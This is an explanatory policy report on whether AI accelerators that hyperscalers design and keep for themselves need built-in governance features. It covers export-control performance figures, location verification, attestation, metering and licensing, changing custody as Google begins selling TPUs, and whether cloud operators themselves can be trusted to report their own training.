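# Do AI chips that cloud companies build for themselves and never sell need built-in governance features?

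## What are in-house AI chips, and what is a chip-level governance feature?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia, the best-known supplier, designs accelerators and sells them to other companies. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta buy Nvidia's chips in large numbers, but each also designs its own. All four are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers worldwide. Until recently, they did not sell the chips they designed. A customer could rent time on a Google chip, for example, but could not buy one. An in-house chip is an accelerator that a hyperscaler designs and uses only in data centers it controls. A merchant chip, such as Nvidia's, is an accelerator designed for sale to others.

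Governments care about accelerators because they are among the few ingredients of AI that officials can count. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that accelerators are physical objects whose supply a handful of companies control. One proposal is therefore to build oversight into the chip. A governance feature is a function in a chip or its firmware (the low-level code that runs the device) that reports, proves or limits where or how someone uses the chip. The verifier is the party that wants this assurance, such as a regulator, a foreign state or an auditor.

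Most such proposals are aimed at merchant chips. An in-house chip is designed and owned by the same company that acts as its operator, meaning the company that physically holds and runs the hardware. It is not obvious what a governance feature would add in that case, or for whom.

### The four chip families

Google's Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is the oldest of the four families and has been in development for more than a decade. Google trains and runs its Gemini models on TPUs and rents them to tenants, customers that use an operator's computing without holding the chips. The seventh generation is called Ironwood. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* describes it as the latest TPU available to cloud customers and lists 9,216 chips in a full pod, a group of chips wired together to work as one machine. In April 2026, Google announced the eighth generation, a pair of chips called TPU 8t and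 TPU 8i. Some trade reports confuse the two generations.

Google built the 8t for large-scale training and the 8i for serving, which means answering users' requests with a finished model, according to Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*. The chips' roles differ only for efficiency. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, notes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both chips can run either kind of work. A regulator therefore could not tell from the label what a given chip is doing.

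Amazon's AI chip family is Trainium, developed by its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. Amazon uses the chips both to train models and to run trained models, which is called inference. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, the company unveiled a variant of the current Trainium3 for faster inference. Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. Amazon expects it to have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, according to *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

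Microsoft started later, announcing its first Maia accelerator in 2023. In January 2026 it followed with Maia 200, which is designed for inference in the data centers of Azure, its cloud business. Meta's chip is the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA). Meta first built it for the ranking and recommendation models that choose which posts and ads people see on Facebook and Instagram. The early MTIA is the purest example of an in-house chip because Meta designed it for its own services and had no cloud customers using it.

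"In-house" describes how a company uses a chip, and that use can change. Google has begun to sell TPU systems, and the title of *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) indicates that Amazon now sells its own chips too.

### From design to data center

Google's engineers decide what an Ironwood chip will compute and how it will connect to neighboring chips. A design partner, which for most TPU generations has been the American chip company Broadcom, turns that plan into a physical layout that a factory can print. A foundry, in practice TSMC of Taiwan, prints the layout onto silicon. A packaging plant then assembles the chip from two smaller dies, or chiplets, each with its own stacks of fast memory. A server manufacturer mounts the packages on boards, four chips to a host computer. In the data center, technicians wire the boards into cubes of 64 chips,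 and up to 144 cubes make a pod. Tenants reach the machine only over a network.

The Nvidia H100, the merchant chip used as the example in most of the governance literature, starts out in much the same way: Nvidia designs it and TSMC manufactures it. After packaging, its path differs from that of an in-house chip. Some H100s go through resellers such as PNY, whose datasheet, *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, lists the chip under PNY's own part number. Nvidia also supplies the H100 to server makers, who sell complete machines with up to eight of them. The buyer of a machine may run it, rent it out or resell it, perhaps in another country. Custody, meaning physical possession and day-to-day control rather than ownership or remote use, changes at each of these steps. After the first step, Nvidia has no direct way of knowing where the chip is.

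The foundry, the packager, the server maker and the freight company each hold Google's Ironwood chips for a time. The chips normally cross a border on their way out of Asia, and Google pays its suppliers for finished parts, which is a sale of sorts. But the buyer in that sale is the company that commissioned the chips. The designer of an in-house chip doesn't then sell it to somebody with other interests. A thief could still take one from a warehouse or truck, and a hyperscaler could still ship its own chips to its own building abroad.

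### How regulators measure a chip

US export controls sort accelerators by a figure called total processing performance, or TPP. The definition comes from Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), a rule by the export-control office of the US Department of Commerce:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of 2 is included because each step counts as two operations on datasheets, so in practice one can multiply the datasheet's operations per second by the bit length. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. A chip typically works faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length puts the different speeds on one scale.

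If a chip reaches different values at different bit lengths, the rule uses the highest one. The rate must be the one for dense calculation, which doesn't use sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero.

The second detail matters for the H100. On its product page, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the SXM version, which goes into large servers, and marks the figure with an asterisk. In an early datasheet for the same chip, NVIDIA (2024) explained that the asterisked figures assume sparsity and are half as high without it. The dense rate is therefore 1,979 trillion operations per second, which multiplied by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. Google lists 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second for Ironwood, with no such footnote, which gives a TPP of about 36,900. Ironwood's headline figure is about 17 percent higher than the H100's, but its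 TPP, the measure the regulator uses, is 2.3 times as high.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second, dense (trillions) | 8-bit operations per second, dense (trillions) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (SXM) | about 990 | 1,979 | about 15,800 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 459 | about 7,300 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 918 | 918 | about 14,700 |
| TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 | about 36,900 |

The older TPUs show why a chip's TPP has to be the highest value across number lengths. The v5p runs no faster with shorter numbers, so its 8-bit rate alone would give a TPP of under 3,700, while its 16-bit rate gives twice that. The choice matters legally because the 2023 rule's main threshold, 4,800, falls between the two. Every chip in the table is above that threshold, Ironwood by a factor of more than seven. Google's peak figure for the 8t, 12.6 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, gives a TPP of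 about 50,400.

So in-house chips are not in a lesser class on performance. The 2023 rule's list of covered circuits includes tensor processing units (TPUs). But the rule regulates the movement of chips to certain destinations, so it does not restrict a TPU that stays in Iowa.

### What the features do

Governance features fall into four broad families: location verification, attestation, metering of use, and licensing or other limits on use. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is the most useful guide to their readiness and rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no new research. Mechanisms rated "requires R&D" look technically plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to implementation.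 Some mechanisms get more than one rating because they have an easy version and a hard version.

Ansari based the ratings on published work and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The evidence for accelerators comes largely from the H100. The ratings therefore describe the publicly known state of the art, and a TPU or Trainium could be ahead of it or behind it.

**Location verification** estimates how far away a chip is by timing its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. In practice it is closer, because signals in optical fiber move at about two-thirds of that speed.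 Measurements from several servers in different places narrow down the chip's location.

An owner can delay a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away, and a regulator can treat an unexplained delay as a bad sign. O'Gara and colleagues worry more about two other attacks. The owner can make a chip seem closer than it is by using a private fiber line that is faster than the ordinary internet routes assumed in distance estimates. The owner can also extract the secret key and load it onto another device in a permitted place, which defeats the scheme altogether. Ansari considers the software version feasible in the near term, citing an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. A hardware version that withstands serious tampering still requires R&D.

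**Attestation** is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. The signing key sits in a root of trust, a small protected circuit that also checks the first code the device runs. A verifier with the matching public key can check that the statement came from a genuine device and has not been altered. Nvidia already sells the H100 with built-in "confidential computing", which includes attestation, so that tenants can check a machine before they trust it with their data. Ansari therefore rates attestation as near-term where it builds on such products. A version fit for governance is further off, because existing products protect a tenant from a prying host or neighbor, while a verifier may need protection from a state that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory.

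**Metering** counts the work a chip does. The chip might count arithmetic operations, clock cycles, energy or data moved to and from memory, and it signs the total so that nobody can lower it undetected. Laws that impose duties on models above a certain amount of training computation, such as the EU's AI Act, currently depend on developers' own figures, and a signed total would give a verifier something to compare them with. The H100 has counters for many of these quantities, but Nvidia added them for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest basis for a meter against someone determined to cheat. On-chip metering is rated "requires R&D".

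Better chip engineering also will not stop an operator from splitting a training run across sites and reporting only some of them. The verifier would then receive accurate meter readings from too few chips, so it needs an independent estimate of how many chips there are.

**Licensing** limits how much a chip can compute, rather than only measuring it. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, an authority issues a digital license for a set amount of computation. The chip checks the authority's signature against a public key in memory that the owner cannot change. A serial number stops the owner from using the same license twice, and a device number stops the owner from sharing it among chips. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until a new license arrives. Intel already sells a similar service, in which customers pay to unlock functions of a processor they own.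 Ansari rates off-switches and hardware licensing as requiring R&D, and adds that remote shutdown is politically speculative, since few states would let a foreign party control the switch.

Other limits of this kind restrict the connections between chips. Frontier training needs thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed, so a chip that connects quickly only to an approved group would be of little use in a larger cluster. Ansari calls the on-chip version of this limit speculative. The limit may also be becoming less useful, because developers can now train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

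| Family | What a verifier gets | Readiness according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A maximum distance from known servers | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Attestation | Signed evidence of a device's identity and software | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D against a state with physical access |
| Metering | A signed count of work done | Requires R&D |
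| Licensing and limits on use | Power to slow or stop a chip | Requires R&D for licenses and off-switches; speculative for on-chip network limits |

Ansari gives none of the four families the top rating, "currently deployable". The mechanisms that do get it include cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection and a cloud company's power to refuse a customer. All of them work with existing chips, and most rely on the operator.

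How long a feature would take to arrive depends on where its designers put it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that building new circuits into all the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones in frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The design stage may already be getting shorter. According to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), Amazon had AI agents run hundreds of power-saving experiments on its chip circuits in parallel, which took under a week instead of months. The estimate for replacing the old chips looks more reliable, because replacement depends on factories and budgets.

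Firmware is quicker, because an update can reach chips already in use. Modern accelerators generally accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so adding a feature this way requires the manufacturer's help. For a merchant chip, a manufacturer such as Nvidia would have to agree, and the update would then have to reach owners around the world. A hyperscaler could update its own chips in its own data centers without asking customers, but it would also be writing the code meant to monitor it.

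### The missing sale

The literature mostly ties these features to a sale or an export, where they make up for the seller's loss of custody. O'Gara and colleagues present location verification as a way for chip owners to show that their chips have not gone to a forbidden buyer, and they suggest licenses for chips exported to countries where theft or resale is likely. Ansari points out that export controls assume somebody can check what happens to a chip after it is sold, but provide no way to do so.

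A hyperscaler keeps control of the chips it builds for itself. Google does not need a timed signal to find out whether a pod is in Virginia, and it can cut off a tenant without an off-switch in the silicon. If the worry is smuggling or a malicious tenant, the operator already has most of what a chip-level feature would provide, and the law could require the operator to use it. Petrie and Aarne accept this for domestic regulation, saying that trusted intermediaries such as cloud providers could verify how customers use accelerators.

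They do not extend the point to international agreements, where there may be no company or agency that every party would trust with such a close view of its AI program. A Chinese official has little reason to take Google's word for what its TPUs are doing, and an American regulator may not want to either if the training run is Google's. In those cases the doubt arises because the operator holds the chips, and it is much less clear that a duty on the operator could replace evidence from the hardware.

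## Are these chips still kept in-house?

Some of these chips are no longer kept in-house. Google now sells TPU systems to customers who install them in their own data centers, and Amazon appears to be moving toward doing the same with Trainium. Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA still appear to be kept in-house. But Google's sales only began in 2026, and most TPUs are probably still in data centers that Google controls. An exemption for in-house chips would leave out a large part of the world's AI computing, including machines that train some of the most capable models.

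### How Google became a chip seller

For years, outsiders could use a TPU only by renting time on it in Google's cloud. These rentals can be very large. In October 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ordered up to a million TPUs. In February 2026 Meta also agreed to rent TPUs, although it designs its own accelerator.

TPUs also began to appear in data centers that Google does not run. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the first companies to operate them outside Google's cloud were "neoclouds", younger firms that mainly rent out accelerators. Parekh's example is Fluidstack, which hosts TPUs in its data centers.

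Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on its April 29, 2026 earnings call that it would begin selling TPU hardware to selected customers. It had already included these hardware sales in its cloud backlog (the value of signed contracts not yet fulfilled) and expected most of the revenue in 2027 (MarketBeat, 2026).

Alphabet started delivering TPU systems in the second quarter. On the July call, its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said the first had gone to customers' data centers. She expected only a small part of the revenue from existing sales agreements to arrive in 2026 and "the vast majority" in 2027, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) described the chips as starting to move from a cloud-only product to a hardware business.

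Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU 'Extraordinary Demand'* that by the third quarter, sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to growth in Google's cloud revenue, which had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion. Alphabet gave no figure for the TPU sales. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said on the October call that growth was very strong even without those sales.

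Kurian also counted more than 100 "significant TPU customers". These customers start out on Google's cloud, so the number doesn't mean that 100 companies have TPUs on their own premises. According to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report of the same call, Google has a signed contract for all the TPU inventory it is building up for sale. This is more useful to a regulator than the customer count because it means Google knows before shipping which systems will go to outsiders.

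Some of the chips reach users through other companies. Google sells TPUs through a cloud computing joint venture it set up with the investment firm Blackstone, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Google also has an agreement with the infrastructure provider Crux AI to offer TPU systems to customers. On October 27, 2026, Google and Oracle announced that Oracle's cloud would offer TPUs from 2027. Oracle says this will make it the first hyperscaler other than Google to do so, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). The technology news site The Information reported the same week that OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs, on terms that are not public.

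Analysts expect Google's TPU sales to grow quickly. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley forecasts that Google will sell TPU systems drawing 0.3 gigawatts of power in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, with sales of $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. Evercore ISI, an investment research firm, expects $75 billion in 2027 and $113 billion in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026). The two forecasts are close, but Alphabet hasn't disclosed its current TPU sales, so neither starts from a confirmed figure.

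### Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

The evidence on Amazon is thinner. In November 2026 the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch ran the headline *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか*, which describes both Google and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, as expanding the supply of their custom AI chips. That could mean more rentals as well as sales, although Xie and colleagues' title refers to sales. It is unclear how many Trainium chips have left Amazon's custody, and on what terms. A lawmaker drafting an exemption today would be unwise to assume that Trainium chips will stay in Amazon's buildings.

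Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA still count as in-house chips, judging by what the companies built them to do. That doesn't rule out a later sale, since Google's TPU also began as an in-house chip.

A fifth design is an accelerator that OpenAI developed with Broadcom, Google's longtime partner on the TPU, and planned to deploy by the end of 2026. OpenAI is not a hyperscaler and relies on partners such as Oracle for data centers. If one of those partners runs the new chip, OpenAI will be its designer and main user but won't hold it. An exemption for companies that "use their own chips" might cover that case, but one for companies that hold their own chips would not.

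### A ladder of custody

The table lists these deals by how much control the designer gives up, starting with the arrangement in which it gives up none.

| Arrangement | Example | Who holds the chips | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own use | Google training Gemini on TPUs | Google | Google |
| Rental from the designer's own site | Meta's TPU deal of February 2026 | Google | Meta |
| Designer's chips in another firm's building | TPUs hosted by Fluidstack | Fluidstack, though Google may keep some control | Tenants |
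| Joint venture | Google's cloud company with Blackstone | Depends on the venture's terms | The venture's tenants |
| Outright sale | TPU systems delivered to customers since the second quarter of 2026 | The customer | The customer or its tenants |

Google keeps physical possession of the TPUs it uses itself or rents to customers through its cloud. When chips are hosted in another company's building, that company controls physical access and supplies the power, while the designer may still own the chips and manage their software. Custody in a joint venture depends on details that outsiders rarely see, such as which partner employs the technicians and which can order a machine to be moved.

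After a sale, the buyer decides where the chip goes and who may use it, although Google may keep some influence. Kurian describes a TPU system as hardware, networking, system software and compilers (the programs that translate a developer's code into instructions for the chip) sold as one package, so buyers will probably depend on Google for software updates. They can still refuse to let Google staff visit their sites.

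Companies that buy the chips can also rent them out. According to The Information, Oracle is buying TPUs and plans to offer them to large customers it shares with Google. Oracle will then operate the chips, and its tenants will run programs on them. These TPUs will pass from designer to buyer to tenant, much as H100s do.

One customer can use several of these arrangements at once. In its IPO filing, Anthropic disclosed $161.2 billion in five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom and $114.5 billion in commitments to Google Cloud, some of which may be for other services. But IEEE ComSoc names Anthropic as a customer to which Google sells TPU systems directly. The two accounts could describe different chips, or the same chips with "sale" used more loosely in one than in the other. A customer that leases hardware doesn't own it but may well have custody of it, so a rule that applied only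 when ownership changed could miss such a lease even if the chips were in Anthropic's own data center.

### How large is the in-house share?

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of AI chips. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Ironwood is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so if Anthropic's order for up to a million TPUs were all Ironwood chips, it would equal up to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses rated speeds, which can be quite different from a chip's performance in real work.

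The harder part is finding out how many chips there are, because Google does not publish the number of TPUs it acquires. Epoch AI works it out from money. Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, so the group estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's comments on its earnings and from press reports. It then estimates what a TPU costs to make, component by component, and adds Broadcom's profit. In simplified form:

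number of TPUs = Google's spending on TPUs ÷ price per TPU

price per TPU = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

Small errors in the margin matter. Suppose a chip costs $5,000 to make and Google spends $10 billion. If Broadcom's margin is 50 percent, the price is $10,000 and Google gets a million chips. If the margin is 60 percent, the price is $12,500 and Google gets only 800,000. (These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates of the real costs.)

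Epoch AI bases its estimate for Amazon mainly on a figure the company disclosed for Trainium2, an earlier generation, along with evidence from large data centers and analysts' estimates. The known data centers set a reliable minimum, but Epoch AI is less confident in its central estimate for Trainium than in its figures for any other designer.

Most of Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it, so if the central estimate for a chip were 3 million, the true number would probably be between 2 million and 4.5 million. Epoch AI could test its similar method for Nvidia against figures that Nvidia's chief executive made public. It estimated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, by October 2025, while the disclosed figure was 3 million. That is reasonably close, but Nvidia is the best-documented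 company in the business. Google has published no total that would allow the same test for TPUs.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world's total AI computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's chips supplied just over 60 percent of it, and Google's and Amazon's supplied most of the rest, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a summary of the estimates. Google's and Amazon's in-house chips together therefore supplied between 20 and 40 percent, or roughly 3 to 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does not track Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA, so the share for all four hyperscalers would be somewhat higher.

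These figures describe the market just before Google started selling hardware, so they are a fairly clean measure of what "in-house" used to cover. But they are becoming outdated. The world's stock of AI computing had been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and even if growth has slowed since, chips delivered in 2026 probably account for most of today's total. It will also become harder to tell who has the newer TPUs, because once other companies pay for TPU systems, Broadcom's revenue no longer shows how many chips Google has bought.

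Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. That figure covers every tracked accelerator they own, including a great many from Nvidia, so it doesn't measure the in-house share. Epoch AI also finds that Google owned the most AI computing of any company at that point, mainly because of its TPUs.

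The size of an exemption would therefore depend on its wording. An exemption for every chip that a hyperscaler designs would cover at least a fifth of the world's AI computing, and it would still apply to TPUs after Google sold them to a bank or to Oracle. Exempting a chip only while its designer holds it would cover nearly as much today, but less as sales grow. Exempting any accelerator that a hyperscaler runs in its own data centers, on the grounds that a known company has custody, could cover well over half of the world's AI computing.

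### Which frontier models run on them?

In-house chips matter more than their share of computing power suggests, because two of the leading AI developers, Google and Anthropic, train on them. Google's Gemini 4 was in training in July 2026, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Google released the first version, Argon, in October and announced a stronger one, Carbon, on its third-quarter call. It is giving Carbon to a group of trusted cyber-defenders before wider release, and the US government is testing it. An exemption for in-house chips would cover the hardware behind a model that Google considers too sensitive to release to everyone at once.

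Anthropic has trained Claude models on Google's TPU chips and also uses Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. Its dependence on TPUs is set to grow. Parekh arrives at a total of roughly $400 billion, about half of Anthropic's total computing commitments, by adding together the Broadcom leases, the Google Cloud commitments and a further $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic may spend on TPU computing from 2028 to 2031. This is an upper estimate of the TPU share because it counts the whole Google Cloud contract.

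OpenAI is closer to Nvidia, whose chief executive wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending about $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. But OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to lead the adaptation of its frontier models to TPUs, for both training and inference. Maia 200, an inference chip, and MTIA, which began as a chip for ranking and recommendation, matter less here.

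Google doesn't have enough TPUs to meet demand. On the July call, Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said that Google first allocates what it needs to develop its own frontier models, and that cloud customers, consumer products and hardware buyers compete for the rest. As long as the shortage lasts, Google will sell TPUs it can spare from frontier training and keep the ones it uses for that training in-house.

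## Whom is chip governance meant to constrain, and is the cloud operator one of them?

People who propose chip governance want to constrain different actors. Some worry about smugglers, others about customers who rent computing under false names or governments that cheat on treaties. Keeping chips in-house helps a lot against smuggling, but it does nothing to restrain governments and can make the cloud operator itself harder to check.

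### Smugglers and thieves

The verifier is usually the US government, which fears that AI chips will reach buyers it has barred. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale diversion of chips to countries under US export controls.

Hyperscalers and the government both want to prevent chip theft. A stolen TPU is a loss to Google, which has no reason to help the thief. Keeping chips in-house also lowers the risk, because there is no buyer who could pass them on. Ansari notes that re-exporting chips through third countries is one known way around the controls. A thief would probably also get less use out of stolen TPUs than stolen H100s, since Google designed its chips to work with its own boards, network and software.

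A chip that a cloud company never sells is most vulnerable to diversion on its way from the factory and at the end of its life. A retired accelerator still works, and the scrap dealer who collects it is outside the company. A law could address this by requiring the operator to account for every chip from delivery to destruction, mostly by keeping an inventory it would want anyway. Location verification might help trace a stolen chip, but only if the thief connected it to a network.

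### Tenants who misuse rented chips

A cloud customer can misuse a chip without physical access to it. A barred company might rent computing through a front company, or a developer might train a model large enough to trigger legal duties without reporting it. The operator is the verifier's natural ally in these cases because it can see the customer and cut off its access.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for relying on operators in this way. It compares them to airlines, which check passengers' identities and can refuse boarding, and to banks, which keep records and help to stop illicit payments. A cloud company would secure the machines, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. It already knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long. It can use this data to estimate how much computation a job has used and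 often whether the job is training or inference. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, although nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that, without access to a tenant's code and data, the cloud operator cannot tell what kind of data the tenant trained on or whether the tenant ran a particular safety test. Confidential computing is designed to prevent that access.

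A tenant can also split a job among several operators. Ansari cites an example from RAND, an American research organization. The language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, and in theory its developers could have presented the work as 58 runs of 10²² operations each. Each operator would then have seen only a customer with modest computing needs. The operators would have a better chance of noticing the split if they shared records.

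Tenants pose less risk than buyers would because a cloud company that keeps its chips can still stop the work. But the operator is a less dependable ally when the tenant is a major partner. Heim and colleagues point to the close financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon, which give both sides a stake in rapid progress. Anthropic's large commitments to Google Cloud raise the same concern about Google.

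### Insiders and intruders

An employee or an outside hacker could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), run an unapproved job or load altered firmware. The cloud operator has strong reasons to prevent these attacks because it would be the victim, and the stolen model may be its own. But it may be less eager to tell a regulator about an attack that succeeded.

Keeping chips in-house has mixed effects on the risk of insider tampering. Fewer companies handle the chip, so fewer people have a chance to tamper with it. However, the same company designs the chip, controls its firmware and runs the data center, so one insider with the right access might be able to tamper with the whole fleet. If the chips were Nvidia H100s, a Google employee who wanted to load altered firmware would also have to get around Nvidia's firmware signing.

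A root of trust and attestation help against this threat, and the operator has its own reasons to want both. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that some on-chip security features are already common because of their cybersecurity benefits. A regulator might set a minimum standard and check that operators meet it, but it would not have to start by suspecting them of lying.

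### The operator itself

Suspicion of the operator is more reasonable when the law limits what the operator itself may do. An operator might train a model above a legal limit, leave a training run out of its reports or skip a required safety test. Google and Meta both design accelerators, run data centers and train frontier models. If either acted as a regulatory intermediary for its own training, it would be reporting on itself.

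There is a serious case for trusting operators anyway. Only a few companies can support frontier training, and regulators know who they are. These companies already follow laws on personal data and child abuse material, so they have compliance staff and some experience with regulation. They also have a lot to lose. Constellation Research reported that Alphabet's July forecast for its 2026 capital spending was $195 billion to $205 billion. A company of that size can't close down after a scandal and reopen under another name, as a chip smuggler's front company can.

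But the same companies have a strong motive to cheat. Heim and colleagues want operators to act as intermediaries, but they make a partial exception when the operator and the AI developer are one firm or close partners, warning of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". They name Google as an example of a firm that builds data centers for its own products. A single firm could file false reports without colluding with anyone. O'Gara and colleagues likewise argue that competition may push companies to release models without adequately assessing the risks, and that governments are better placed to insist on safety.

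Google puts its own frontier models first when it allocates its scarce TPUs, and Sundar Pichai called that priority "the foundation for everything we do." A cap on training would therefore restrict the work Google values most, though the priority is not evidence that Google would break a rule.

Whether chip governance needs to constrain the cloud operator depends on the purpose of the rule. A rule against moving the chips in an Ironwood pod to a barred country would barely need to constrain Google, which gains little by breaking it. A regulator could be fairly comfortable with Google's inventory and an occasional visit. A rule against using the same pod to train a model above a certain size without approval would be aimed at Google, because it is among the few companies likely to want such a model. Google would also schedule the training run, measure it and write the report.

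The cap is harder to enforce when a company trains models on its own chips. When Anthropic trains a model on rented TPUs, both Anthropic and Google have records of the job, and a regulator can compare them. When Google trains Gemini on its own TPUs, there is no tenant and no invoice from an outside company. Meta is a mixed case because Google has records of the jobs Meta runs on rented TPUs, but not of those it runs on its own MTIA chips.

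Designing the chip gives the operator another advantage. Ansari sorts potential cheats into three tiers:

- **Commercial actors** mostly attack software, for example by changing firmware or exploiting flaws in a license check.
- **Well-resourced groups other than states** can also attack the hardware, for instance by measuring a chip's power use to work out its secret keys.
- **Nation-states** can take chips apart in specialized laboratories or, more seriously, plant a backdoor during design or manufacture.

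A hyperscaler has the motives of a commercial actor, but when it designs its own chip, it also has the kind of access to the design that Ansari associates with states. A governance feature on Google's chip is therefore weak evidence against Google unless someone else has examined the design and controls the keys.

A domestic regulator doesn't necessarily need a chip-level feature, because with the right legal powers it can demand documents, question engineers, enter buildings and impose fines. Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme for companies that both supply computing and develop AI, with operating licenses and rules on independence as possible later steps. Similarly, banks screen their customers for money laundering, and government examiners still inspect the banks.

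Ansari also thinks that domestic regulation works best with tools that use existing infrastructure, including cloud records, customer checks and workload classification. That judgment applies better to tenants than to the operator's own training, where there is no customer to check, so a law has to cover internal use explicitly. Heim and colleagues would not let an AI company escape the rules by classifying its computing as internal, and their definition of a compute provider includes companies such as Meta that mainly supply themselves.

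### The operator's own government

Under an international agreement, the verifier may be a foreign state worried that a government and its companies will hide a violation together. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led report, calls the state that must show its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. If the United States were the Prover, it would have to account for Google's data centers.

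An honest company would not fully solve this problem, because its government can give it orders. Heim and colleagues mention China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires companies to assist state intelligence work when directed. They also report that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. A foreign state therefore has good reason not to treat an operator's records as independent of the operator's government. Ansari rates cloud records as a strong fit for domestic regulation but of limited use for verifying a treaty.

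Keeping chips in-house also raises this risk, because a single company under one government may design the chip, operate it and be its main user, with no foreign seller or customer to notice anything odd. An American official would have the same worry about a Chinese company running accelerators it designed itself.

### What treaty proposals would require of large data centers

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) provides a full draft treaty. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

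Any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The definition of an AI chip explicitly includes TPUs and makes no exception for chips that are never sold. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), seven Ironwood TPUs exceed the limit, and a full pod equals about 21,500 H100s.

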